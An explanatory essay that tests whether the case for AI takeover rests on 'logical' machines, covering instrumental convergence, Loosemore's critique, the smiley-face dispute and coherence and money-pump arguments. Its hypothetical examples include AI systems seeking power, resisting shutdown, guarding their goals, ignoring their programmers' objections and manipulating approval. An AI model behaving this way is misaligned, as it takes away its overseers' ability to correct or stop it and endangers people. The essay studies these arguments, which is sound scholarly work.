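# Does the argument for AI takeover require logical machines?

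## The takeover argument and what "logical" can mean in it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Loss of control is a broader idea, covering any situation where humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not a system aimed at that. People have worried about this since the early days of computing, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. Experts disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes some who find even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

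Some critics say the argument for AI takeover works only for machines that are "logical", in that they follow a stated goal to the letter or maximise a single quantity. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. If they have goals, nobody has written those goals down. Judging the criticism requires a clear statement of the argument and some care with the word "logical", which people use for at least four different properties.

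### The argument in five premises

The argument exists in many versions, but most of them share this core:

1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion and political or military strategy.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals. They will be goal-directed, meaning that they steer towards an outcome across varied circumstances and change course when obstacles arise.
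3. Some of those goals will differ from what humans want.
4. Most goals of that kind favour gaining power, so some of the systems will try to gain it at humans' expense.
5. The systems that try will be able to win.

A leading version comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He assigns a probability to each of six premises, conditional on the ones before it, and combines them into an estimate of roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The systems he has in mind make and carry out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over humans. He also tries to avoid relying on "utility function maximization" and to answer objections raised since machine learning became prominent. So at least one careful defender does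 not intend the argument to depend on narrowly logical machines, though he could rely on that assumption without meaning to.

To look for flaws in the argument, Katja Grace (2022) reduces it to three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*: very capable systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be terrible by human standards, and systems with such goals will then determine the future.

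Premise 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, a machine can neither win at Go nor cure a disease once someone has switched it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's wording. The first is that these steps would help with a wide range of goals. The second, which Premise 4 needs, is that a wide range of intelligent agents will therefore probably take them.

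People dispute premises 3 and 5 for reasons that have little to do with logic. The best-known recent statement of the case is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for decades. In a review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) concludes that the book does not settle how hard it is to give an AI system acceptable goals, whether a system with bad goals would defeat humanity, or what would happen before such a system exists.

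### Written rules and trained networks

A rule-based program is a set of instructions that a person wrote. In an old junk-mail filter, for example, the programmer writes a rule that a message from an unknown sender containing the words "you have won" goes into the junk folder, and anyone who wonders why a message landed there can look up the rule. If such a program has an aim, it is an explicit goal, meaning a statement or formula that someone put into the program and that the program consults. An old-fashioned chess program, for instance, contains a formula for scoring positions and picks the move that leads to the best score.

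Developers build a learned system differently. They set up a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. They give the network a message, which it classifies as junk or not. When the classification is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to move the output a little closer to the right answer. After many rounds the network sorts mail well, including mail unlike anything in its examples, although nobody has given it a rule for sorting. Bengio and colleagues describe the same process in networks for images, where the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without any programmer coding either.

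The drawback is that people cannot easily read the resulting system. Engineers can go through ordinary software line by line, but, as Kraus puts it, nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted".

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict what comes next in a large body of text. They then refine it. One method is reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, and adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may depend on what human raters prefer, or on a check that mathematics or computer code is correct. An AI agent is a language model with extra software that lets it plan, use tools and act in the world with limited human oversight. It might search the web, edit files and run programs over many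 steps.

Developers write precise formulas for the prediction score and the reward. These formulas are used to adjust the weights during training, but the finished model does not ordinarily use them when it acts. They also capture only part of what developers intend. Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting the next word and giving people accurate, helpful answers are only partly the same aim. If training leaves a model with a tendency to bring about an outcome that nobody wrote down, that tendency is a learned goal. A user can type an instruction in plain words, but what the model does with it also depends on the weights. The computer carries out the network's arithmetic exactly, but we cannot infer from this how the model will behave, just as we cannot infer from the chemistry of neurons whether a person is reasonable.

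### Alexander's question

Much of the takeover argument took shape before learned systems became dominant. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, asked whether that mattered in his 2016 essay *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* He warns at the start that he is speculating without expertise. He describes the prevailing picture of AI as highly strategic agents that try to maximise goals someone has programmed into them, and presents two views of the new neural networks.

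On what Alexander called the engineer's perspective, the networks are only tools for recognising things. A machine that wanted to make paperclips might use one to recognise a paperclip, but its desire for paperclips would come from another component, probably one that looks more like normal programming. The biologist's perspective starts from the brain, where similar cells handle perception and motivation. If networks can handle perception, slightly altered networks can probably handle motivation, and the result would be closer to the "vague mishmash of desires" that humans have. Alexander hoped that such a machine might want paperclips roughly as people want sex, strongly but without subordinating everything else to it. He ended with a worry about MIRI, whose basic assumption, he thought, was that AIs would be "entities of pure code and logic".

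Yudkowsky replied in the comments that MIRI had made no such assumption. Its researchers had worked in a logical setting to isolate the difficulty of an AI reasoning about modified versions of itself, and they knew that logic represents real life badly. He added that he had written several posts on why advanced AI would not be of the old rule-based type. His reply is good evidence of what MIRI believed, but it doesn't settle whether each premise of the takeover argument holds for a machine with a mishmash of desires, which was the more interesting half of Alexander's question.

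The biologist's perspective has held up better on how AI is built, since in today's agents a trained network both interprets the situation and chooses what to do. Defenders of the argument have adjusted, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists several accounts of the danger that start from modern training methods. One is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 claim that the most straightforward way to develop advanced AI would probably lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.

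Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, still makes this complaint. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he objects to a hidden assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He reports that Anthropic's researchers find models far more psychologically complex than that. Yet he accepts a weaker form of the argument, in which models develop many strange behaviours, some fraction of these will be coherent and persistent, and some fraction will be destructive. He thinks this is enough for a real risk. Because his company sells AI, he has a reason to doubt that disaster is inevitable, but conceding a real risk goes against that interest.

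### Four senses of "logical"

Alexander's essay does not distinguish between several properties an AI might have. It mentions programmed goals, maximisation and strategy, and also an AI that concludes that happiness is good and therefore injects everybody with heroin. The paperclip maximiser, the standard example in this literature, has all of these properties. Someone programs a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it skilfully turns the whole world into paperclips without reconsidering. However, a machine can have some of these properties without the others, and they bear on different premises.

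The popular sense of "logical", meaning "without emotion", does not matter to the argument, because a chess engine defends its queen and wins without feeling anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists it as a common misconception that an AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

A system may be logical in its construction, meaning that programmers built it from explicit symbols and goals. An everyday example is the software that checks expense claims in a large firm, which has a written goal of keeping claims within a budget. It can lack all the other properties. It may send odd-looking claims to a human, so it need not treat its own verdict as final. Two departments may have written conflicting rules, so that it ranks travel above training, training above equipment and equipment above travel. It also never looks for new ways to save money. Grace imagines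 a larger system of this kind, a household robot made of a huge number of "if this, then that" reflexes, which reliably tidies a house but would not discover strange new ways to do so. Explicit construction bears on premises 2 and 3. If only a written goal can drive a machine, a learned system may pursue nothing, and nobody can have written its goal down wrongly.

"Logical" can also mean literal-minded. A doorman with orders to admit nobody without a pass is literal-minded if he turns away the fire brigade and won't consider that he might have misunderstood. He is literal-minded even though nobody programmed him, and he may have inconsistent preferences and plan badly. Thorstad quotes a thought experiment about a literal-minded machine by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours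 to every living human in order to run medical trials. The critic Richard Loosemore attacks this picture of a machine that cannot doubt its own conclusions. Literal-mindedness is relevant to premise 3 because it is one way a well-meant instruction can become a goal that nobody wanted.

Preference coherence means having preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Among other things, the axioms rule out circular preferences. A cat that always takes fish over chicken, chicken over biscuits and fish over biscuits is coherent in those choices, even though it has no written goals, doesn't follow orders literally and has limited abilities. The extreme case is the expected utility maximiser, an agent that always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale.

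Grace thinks this is the sense that supports premise 4. A maximiser has a reason to take every opportunity that serves its goal, whereas a less coherent system can tend towards an outcome in many circumstances and still pass up an effective chance to bring it about. She describes a spectrum from an ordinary thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. No physical system can do the computation that perfect maximisation requires, so all real systems, including humans, fall somewhere short of it. She says it is an empirical question how far along the spectrum a system must be before it is dangerous.

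The remaining meaning of "logical" is skill at choosing means to ends. Carlsmith gives the example of a traveller who wants to get to New York, so she buys a ticket, double-checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. This is consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions for their predicted outcomes. She can do it even if no goal is written anywhere in her head, her tastes in hotels are inconsistent, and she readily admits to misreading the timetable. This skill bears on premises 2, 4 and 5. It matters for premise 4 because a system has to see that power would be useful before it can seek power for that reason, and for premise 5 because a poor planner is unlikely to beat humanity.

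Philosophers have argued over whether the takeover argument needs any intelligence beyond this skill at finding means to a goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon hold that it does, because a machine able to outdo humans in every domain could also reason about ethics, and would then reconsider a goal such as making paperclips. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the skill is enough. He argues that a machine considering whether to give up paperclips must judge the change by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips, so it will normally keep its goal. This reply assumes that the machine has one definite final goal by which it measures every option, so it depends on something close to preference coherence as well as on skill.

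## Explicit goals and literal obedience

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI described a similar machine that finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build them a good world. Both machines have an explicit goal and follow it literally.

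In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that such machines could never threaten anyone because they contradict themselves. He claims that nobody could build a machine that was both this foolish and clever enough to be unstoppable. If he is right, the takeover argument loses its best-known examples, and perhaps also a reason to expect AI systems to end up with goals that nobody wanted.

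### Two kinds of machine

Loosemore thinks the people who tell these stories all have one design in mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its knowledge consists of atoms, which are symbols that each stand for something in the world, such as Anna or happiness. Logical rules govern how atoms combine into statements, such as "Anna is happy". Every statement has a degree of truth, and the machine derives new statements from old ones using procedures that preserve truth.

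Two restrictions keep this core transparent. No atom may have working parts, because combinations of such atoms could behave unpredictably. Each atom must also have a clear meaning by itself, so happiness can't be a pattern spread over a hundred atoms that mean nothing separately. The designer has more freedom outside the core, where a Canonical Logical AI could still use a neural network to interpret its camera input.

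The last component governs motivation. It contains goals, written in the same language as the machine's knowledge, and machinery that breaks each goal into smaller steps. A function assigns a number to every state of the world, and the machine chooses whatever it expects to score highest. Loosemore sees this as an extension of the goal-planning programs that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the early days of AI. A Canonical Logical AI therefore has an explicit goal and is an expected utility maximiser.

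His alternative is a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many small elements adjust to one another at once and many weak constraints together settle a decision. It works roughly like forty guests choosing seats at a dinner without a seating plan. Most have only mild preferences, such as sitting near the door or away from a cousin, and they move in response to one another until nobody has much reason to move again. The system's elements may have no meaning individually, and they can have working parts of their own.

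Motivation would work the same way, with the system's aims lying in a large number of constraints instead of one master statement such as "maximise happiness". A plan to drug the whole population would presumably conflict with most of what the system had learned about how people like to live. Loosemore expects such a system to be safer because it takes so much context into account, and because no single badly worded goal can ruin it. He also counts the systems of each kind that work at or near the human level, and finds no logical ones and about seven billion swarm ones, all of them human beings.

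### A machine that cannot doubt itself

A logical machine can be uncertain. It might conclude with 93% confidence that dopamine drips are the best way to make people happy. Loosemore objects to the assumption, in the stories, that nothing the machine learns after reaching its conclusion can make it question its own reasoning. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

Yet a machine able to overpower humanity would know a good deal about how reasoning goes wrong. It would know that abstract terms have imprecise boundaries, that its probabilities could be off, and that new information may overturn its beliefs. It would know that engineers may have updated its reasoning software with effects they did not foresee. And since no machine can search through every possibility, it would know that it had stopped searching at a fairly arbitrary point and might have reached a different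 conclusion if it had continued a little longer.

Loosemore imagines the programmers reminding the machine of all this and telling it that its drip plan is a perfect example of a design error. He says the story can continue only if the machine answers "I don't care." The machine would then know it was fallible but act as though it were not, and he finds it incredible that any intelligent system could tolerate that contradiction. He expects the machine to notice the fault and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system, in which case even the worst-designed logical machine would end up safe.

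Loosemore's best evidence that anyone holds this doctrine is a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm about a "Golem Genie", an imaginary being with enormous power that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. He equates the genie's literalness with the doctrine.

Loosemore put forward a stronger version of the argument in an online discussion the following year. He granted that certain planning mechanisms would produce mad plans, but argued that they would do so all the time, from the first day in the laboratory. A machine that ignored overwhelming evidence whenever it conflicted with a plan would keep failing at ordinary tasks and would never learn enough about the world to outsmart anybody. Anyone who tells the dopamine story therefore needs to explain why the machine reasons so well about everything except the dopamine plan.

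### Knowing and caring

The usual reply is that the machine reasons well about this too. Loosemore had posted a version of his paper on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, and a commenter set out the reply in a 2015 exchange titled *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*. In the commenter's account of Yudkowsky's view, the AI listens to the protests, understands them, revises its beliefs and correctly concludes that its programmers now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake. "It just won't care", because its goal is to make people happy, which is different from doing what its programmers want. Here, saying that a machine cares about something means only that the thing affects which actions it chooses.

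An agent can know what someone intended and disregard it without contradiction. A tenant may know that his landlord never meant the lease to allow a drum kit and play the drums anyway, which is inconsiderate but doesn't make his beliefs inconsistent.

A second commenter suggested that Loosemore was really describing "value infallibility". Suppose the machine's actual goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a certain sample as closely as possible. The machine may allow that its logic and its chemistry could be wrong, and take advice on both. But a speech about true happiness or human rights cannot show that the machine has misread its goal, because the goal concerns brain chemistry and the machine has read it correctly.

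Loosemore replied that he had talked to Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper applied the theory of rational economic agents to AI, at the workshop where Loosemore presented his own paper. He said Omohundro "accepted without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in all the types of AI under discussion. We have only Loosemore's account of this private conversation. It is also unclear what Omohundro was agreeing to, because two versions of the doctrine soon emerged in the discussion. In the first, the machine does something foolish because it thinks the action is correct, while in the second it realises the action is foolish but has to do it anyway. Loosemore saw no substantial difference between them and said he had meant something close to the second.

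The difference matters, though, because the machine has a false belief about its own reliability only in the first version. His list of the ways reasoning can fail counts against that kind of machine. In the second version, the machine could accept every item on the list, and whether its behaviour is still "foolish" would then depend on whose aims we measure it by.

In the discussion, Loosemore described a gardening AI that sets out to pick strawberries and becomes certain that it should use a flamethrower, although it knows that this will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen. This machine fails at its own task and would fail at many others, so he seems right that it could never become dangerous. But the dopamine machine succeeds by its own measure, because it produces exactly the brain chemistry specified. Its goal doesn't prevent it from learning medicine or engineering, so it might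 not have a history of failed tasks that would reveal the danger.

The same distinction weakens his prediction that a logical machine would repair itself. A machine that found that it tended to be overconfident would have good reason to correct this, because overconfidence leads to bad plans. It would then pursue the same brain chemistry with better judgement. As Häggström argued about paperclips, a machine normally judges a proposed change by the standard it already has.

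A stronger objection is that the reply assumes the machine stores its goal separately from its beliefs, where evidence about the programmers' wishes cannot change it. A commenter complained that this treats a feature of one architecture as universal. In a system that does not separate values from beliefs, learning what people meant might change what the system aims at. The reply's defender answered that any system that revises its values must do so by some process, and that this process is its real, fixed value. The commenter thought this stretched the word "value" too far, since a program can crash while executing its code without having crashing as a goal.

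The critic seems right that executing code does not by itself keep a system's goals stable. The reply therefore shows that a machine could understand what its makers want and still have no motivation to do it, but not that every machine would be like this.

### The tiny smiling faces

An older dispute shows where a wrong aim might come from. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether such a superintelligence would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

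In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of "obvious contradictory assumptions" for supposing that an AI could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore quotes this with approval, and it is close to his own argument.

In an email to Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) objected to the idea of an AI that looks over its code and hands it back if the code does the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky should decide whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. To Hibbard, the smiley-face story seemed to require an absurd failure of intelligence in one part of an otherwise brilliant system.

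Yudkowsky chose friendliness, and separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a computer only has to check whether their pixels differ. Sorting them into the groups that somebody else has in mind is harder, because no picture contains a label that marks it as a good example. A superintelligence would certainly see that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile, but it might still count both as smiles.

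He developed the point in a later essay, *Magical Categories*. In a simple example, a machine is trained on three smiles, marked as positive, and a collection of frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked as negative. Years later it encounters a molecular smiley face. Some rules that fit all the examples count this as a smile and others do not. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. The examples rule out most of these but still leave far too many. The rule the machine adopts depends on how it generalises, and greater intelligence does not automatically make it generalise as its makers would.

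The essay illustrates this with a story, which Yudkowsky says may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all of the researchers' own photographs correctly but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

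Yudkowsky then supposes that Hibbard solves this problem completely, so that the machine's concept of a smile matches his in every case. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire faces into permanent smiles and copy them. The machine has classified everything correctly, and the mistake was making smiles the aim. This also answers Loosemore's question about why the trouble did not show up earlier, since the same aim produced good behaviour until the machine had other ways to satisfy it.

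Neither failure requires a Canonical Logical AI. Hibbard's machine gets its values from a trained network rather than a written definition of happiness. So removing explicit goals does not remove the danger, although it changes how a machine acquires a wrong aim.

However, we can infer little from the number of possible rules about how often a learner picks a bad one. Real learners are more likely to pick some rules than others, and their biases may be close enough to ours for many purposes. Hibbard had also improved his proposal by 2006. He wanted the machine to keep relearning what human happiness looks like, to give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and to count death as the greatest unhappiness so that it would not kill unhappy people. He asked for a scenario that defeated this version. Yudkowsky called the changes "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and did not work through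 them one by one. He had shown that intelligence alone would not protect Hibbard's machine, but this is weaker than showing that no addition could protect it.

### A machine that defers to its makers

In the dopamine story, the machine's goal doesn't mention what its makers want, and an obvious remedy is to include it. One of the LessWrong commenters considered an AI with the goal of doing whatever its programmers tell it will make humans happy. If this AI proposes the drips and its programmers say no, their answer bears directly on its goal, so they can convince it that it misunderstood them and it will change course. Going ahead anyway would be a mistake by its own standard, and Loosemore's charge of inconsistency would be justified. The reply that the machine knows but doesn't care would not work here, because this machine's goal depends on what its programmers tell it.

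One limit, the commenter noted, is that no argument would persuade this AI to listen to all of humanity instead of its programmers. Much also depends on the exact form of the deference. Yudkowsky had suggested code that checks the AI's goals against what the programmers say they intended, and called it an extremely good idea. But he warned that an AI whose goal was to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might best achieve it by rewiring their brains.

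Yudkowsky had given a more vivid version in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about an imaginary device that grants wishes by changing which future comes about. The device has a regret button, and its makers have set it to avoid almost any future in which the user presses the button. When an unhappy user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him before he can press it, which satisfies the specification. Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard's own 2004 revision, in which people's agreement would shape the machine's idea of happiness, has a similar problem. He expects the machine to mass-produce things that resemble, by its own concepts, programmers saying yes.

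Loosemore has a good answer to the case of the rewired programmers. He argues that an AI that has to check with them before it acts would have to ask before rewiring their brains. In effect, he has a different design in mind. The AI in the case treats approval as a result to bring about, so it has a reason to manufacture it. Loosemore's AI must obtain approval before each action, and the programmers will refuse the surgery.

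That design is considerably safer, but someone still has to decide how fully the AI must describe its plans, and whether approval counts if a slanted description produced it. When a commenter pressed Loosemore for a better final goal, he suggested a long and deliberately vague statement about friendliness that included language against going to extremes. The commenter thought this came close to telling the machine to "do it right". Loosemore had already said that he did not believe in goals expressed as sentences. He preferred to rely on a large number of constraints and give no goal special status. This avoids the problem of wording a goal, but the constraints must still include respect for what people want and give it enough weight.

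### Language models as swarm systems

When Loosemore wrote, the only working examples he could give of his second class were humans. Today's language models are much closer to that class than to Canonical Logical AI. They ordinarily don't work from a written goal, and their individual weights have no clear meaning. Each word they produce depends on many weak influences from the preceding text. If a user asks for help making party guests happy, a model's answer reflects many assumptions the user never mentioned, including that nobody wants a dopamine drip.

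A standard language model does not exactly match Loosemore's relaxation system. The elements of a relaxation system adjust to one another until they settle, whereas a language model passes its input through a series of layers in a fixed order and repeats this for each new piece of text. It also has no guaranteed equivalent of the checking code that Loosemore wanted to put in as secure a place as possible. Because he only outlined his alternative, it is hard to say how much these differences would matter to him.

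Language models have revived the argument over whether an AI that knows what people value will also care about it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asks whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they did, given that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and keep within moral limits pretty well. He does not accuse MIRI of having thought AIs would fail to understand human values. Good behaviour is some evidence of a model's aims as well as its understanding, so it counts for more than a correct answer in an ethics quiz. But Hibbard's machine would also have behaved well while it was weak, so good behaviour under present conditions cannot settle the matter.

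The resemblance to a swarm system does not settle the question either. Sensitivity to context helps a system work out what people mean, but it does not determine how much weight the system gives that meaning when it chooses an action. Loosemore's seven billion examples include embezzlers, who usually understand well what their employers intended. Human minds may be flexible and resistant to silly literal readings, but some people still do terrible things to others who are begging them to stop.

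A swarm system also has a disadvantage that Loosemore does not discuss. Its aims lie in millions of weak constraints, so someone who suspects that they are wrong cannot fix them by correcting a goal statement, as is possible with a Canonical Logical AI.

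## Consistent preferences and expected utility

A system can have preferences without an explicit goal statement. Its aims may be held in millions of weak constraints, but it has preferences if it reliably chooses some things over others. According to an influential argument, a sufficiently capable system's preferences will be so consistent that it behaves as though it were maximising a single quantity. If so, the critics would be right that the takeover argument concerns maximisers, but the argument would still apply to every sufficiently capable AI, because each would become a maximiser however its developers had built it.

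### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for it to count as an expected utility maximiser. The agent chooses between options, which may be certain outcomes or lotteries that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Its preferences must meet four conditions, known as axioms:

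1. Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, it likes tea at least as much as water.
3. Continuity: if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it will swap a certain coffee for a gamble between tea and water when the chance of tea is high enough, and keep the coffee when the chance is low enough.
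4. Independence: if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, as long as the other 70% brings the same thing either way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always favours the option with the higher expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

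EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose tea has a utility of 10, coffee 6 and water 0. A gamble that gives tea with probability p and otherwise water has an expected utility of 10p, so the agent will give up its coffee for the gamble whenever p is above 0.6. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, so doubling all three numbers or adding a million to each would not change the agent's choices.

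The theorem puts no limit on what the agent may want, and the agent doesn't have to calculate anything. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. If he pays for one treatment at $600,000 per life saved and refuses another at $400,000, he could have saved more people with the same money. An administrator who avoids such waste will behave as if he put a constant price on a life, perhaps $500,000, even if he finds the idea repugnant and never thinks of a figure.

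### The money pump

The usual reason given for expecting an AI to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose things it values and get nothing in return. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay 1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer the agent accepts | It now holds | Cash left |
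|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 10 |
| C in exchange for A | C | 9 |
| B in exchange for C | B | 8 |
| A in exchange for B | A | 7 |

The agent has agreed to every trade and is back where it began, but with 3 less. The trader could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money. No utilities fit these preferences, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

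Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, the agent could have refused all three swaps.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses this kind of reasoning to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. For example, he predicts that self-improving systems will "clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions".

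Omohundro explained why in a conference talk that year, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Markets and natural selection already put inconsistent agents at a disadvantage, but only where a competitor is exploiting the inconsistency. A machine that can examine and rewrite itself will also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. It will have a reason to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and a machine that does so becomes an expected utility maximiser. It will then store its utility function explicitly and protect it, because changing the function would change everything the machine does afterwards. It will also resist shutdown and gather resources. Omohundro thinks that even a chess-playing robot would do these things unless its makers designed it very carefully.

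Yudkowsky's version does not depend on a machine that rewrites itself. He regards the money pump as one of a large family of "coherence theorems", which all link avoiding self-defeating behaviour to some form of consistency. He admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But a machine much smarter than us might make only mistakes we can't notice, so it would still look coherent to us.

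The argument is as follows. An agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow dominated strategies. Highly capable AI will not follow dominated strategies, so it will behave as an expected utility maximiser. A powerful maximiser with the wrong utility function is dangerous because of instrumental convergence.

### A robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks the last step fails even if everything before it is sound. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. We can describe each situation the robot might be in by the whole history that led up to it, and define a utility function that awards 1 for the movement the robot would in fact make in that situation and 0 for any other. The robot then gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximises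 utility perfectly even though it won't take over the world.

The same method works for any behaviour, including an agent that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. So if we know only that we can describe an AI as maximising some utility function, we know nothing about what it will do. Nobody can pump money out of the twitching robot either, because it has no preference for anything a trader could take away.

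Shah also questions the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories of the universe and 0 to all others, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong and does little harm. The frightening examples all involve functions that are wrong about something important and push the world hard in one direction, which means they involve goals. Omohundro's argument does too, since he defines an AI as having goals. He reasons from goals to coherence, while Shah objects to people who reason from coherence to goals.

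Katja Grace answered Shah three years later in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agrees that any behaviour could be coherent. A tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris. But Grace thinks it matters whether coherence makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules nothing out. She also points out that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a flattering explanation for its behaviour. Its coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

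Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. We could say that the program wanted precisely this sequence of deals. But if it prefers better memberships and also prefers to save money, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, then it is losing money by its own standards, and both the program and its makers have a reason to change it.

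Grace expects such a change to leave the program's preferences much as they were. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire, such as riding dolphins. It will then pursue balls much as before, but with less waste. Since wasting less also lets an agent move the world further towards what it prefers, Grace concludes that greater coherence will usually make a system more goal-directed.

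This is a good answer to the suggestion that coherence makes no difference, but it applies only to systems that already care about ordinary things like money or balls. Yudkowsky's administrator, for example, wants to save lives from the beginning. The twitching robot has no such preferences, and neither Grace nor Yudkowsky explains why it would acquire any. So Premise 2 of the takeover argument, that some systems will pursue goals, needs other support. Shah allows that people may build goal-directed systems because they are useful, which could support the premise.

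### Options that an agent cannot rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step of the argument. Writers on AI had cited various results as coherence theorems to show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. In 2023 Thornley reviewed these results and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, but their theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which does link maximisation to avoiding dominated strategies, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

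An agent can violate completeness even if it always picks one of the two options it is given, because it may pick arbitrarily without regarding them as equally good. For example, an AI travel agent might have no preference between a week in Rome and a week in the Alps. If it were indifferent, any small improvement would break the tie, so it would prefer Rome with a £10 voucher to the Alps. But it might prefer Rome with the voucher to Rome without it, and still have no preference between either of these and the Alps. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

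No utilities can represent such preferences. If neither version of Rome is better or worse than the Alps, both must have the same utility as the Alps. But Rome with the voucher must also have a higher utility than Rome without it.

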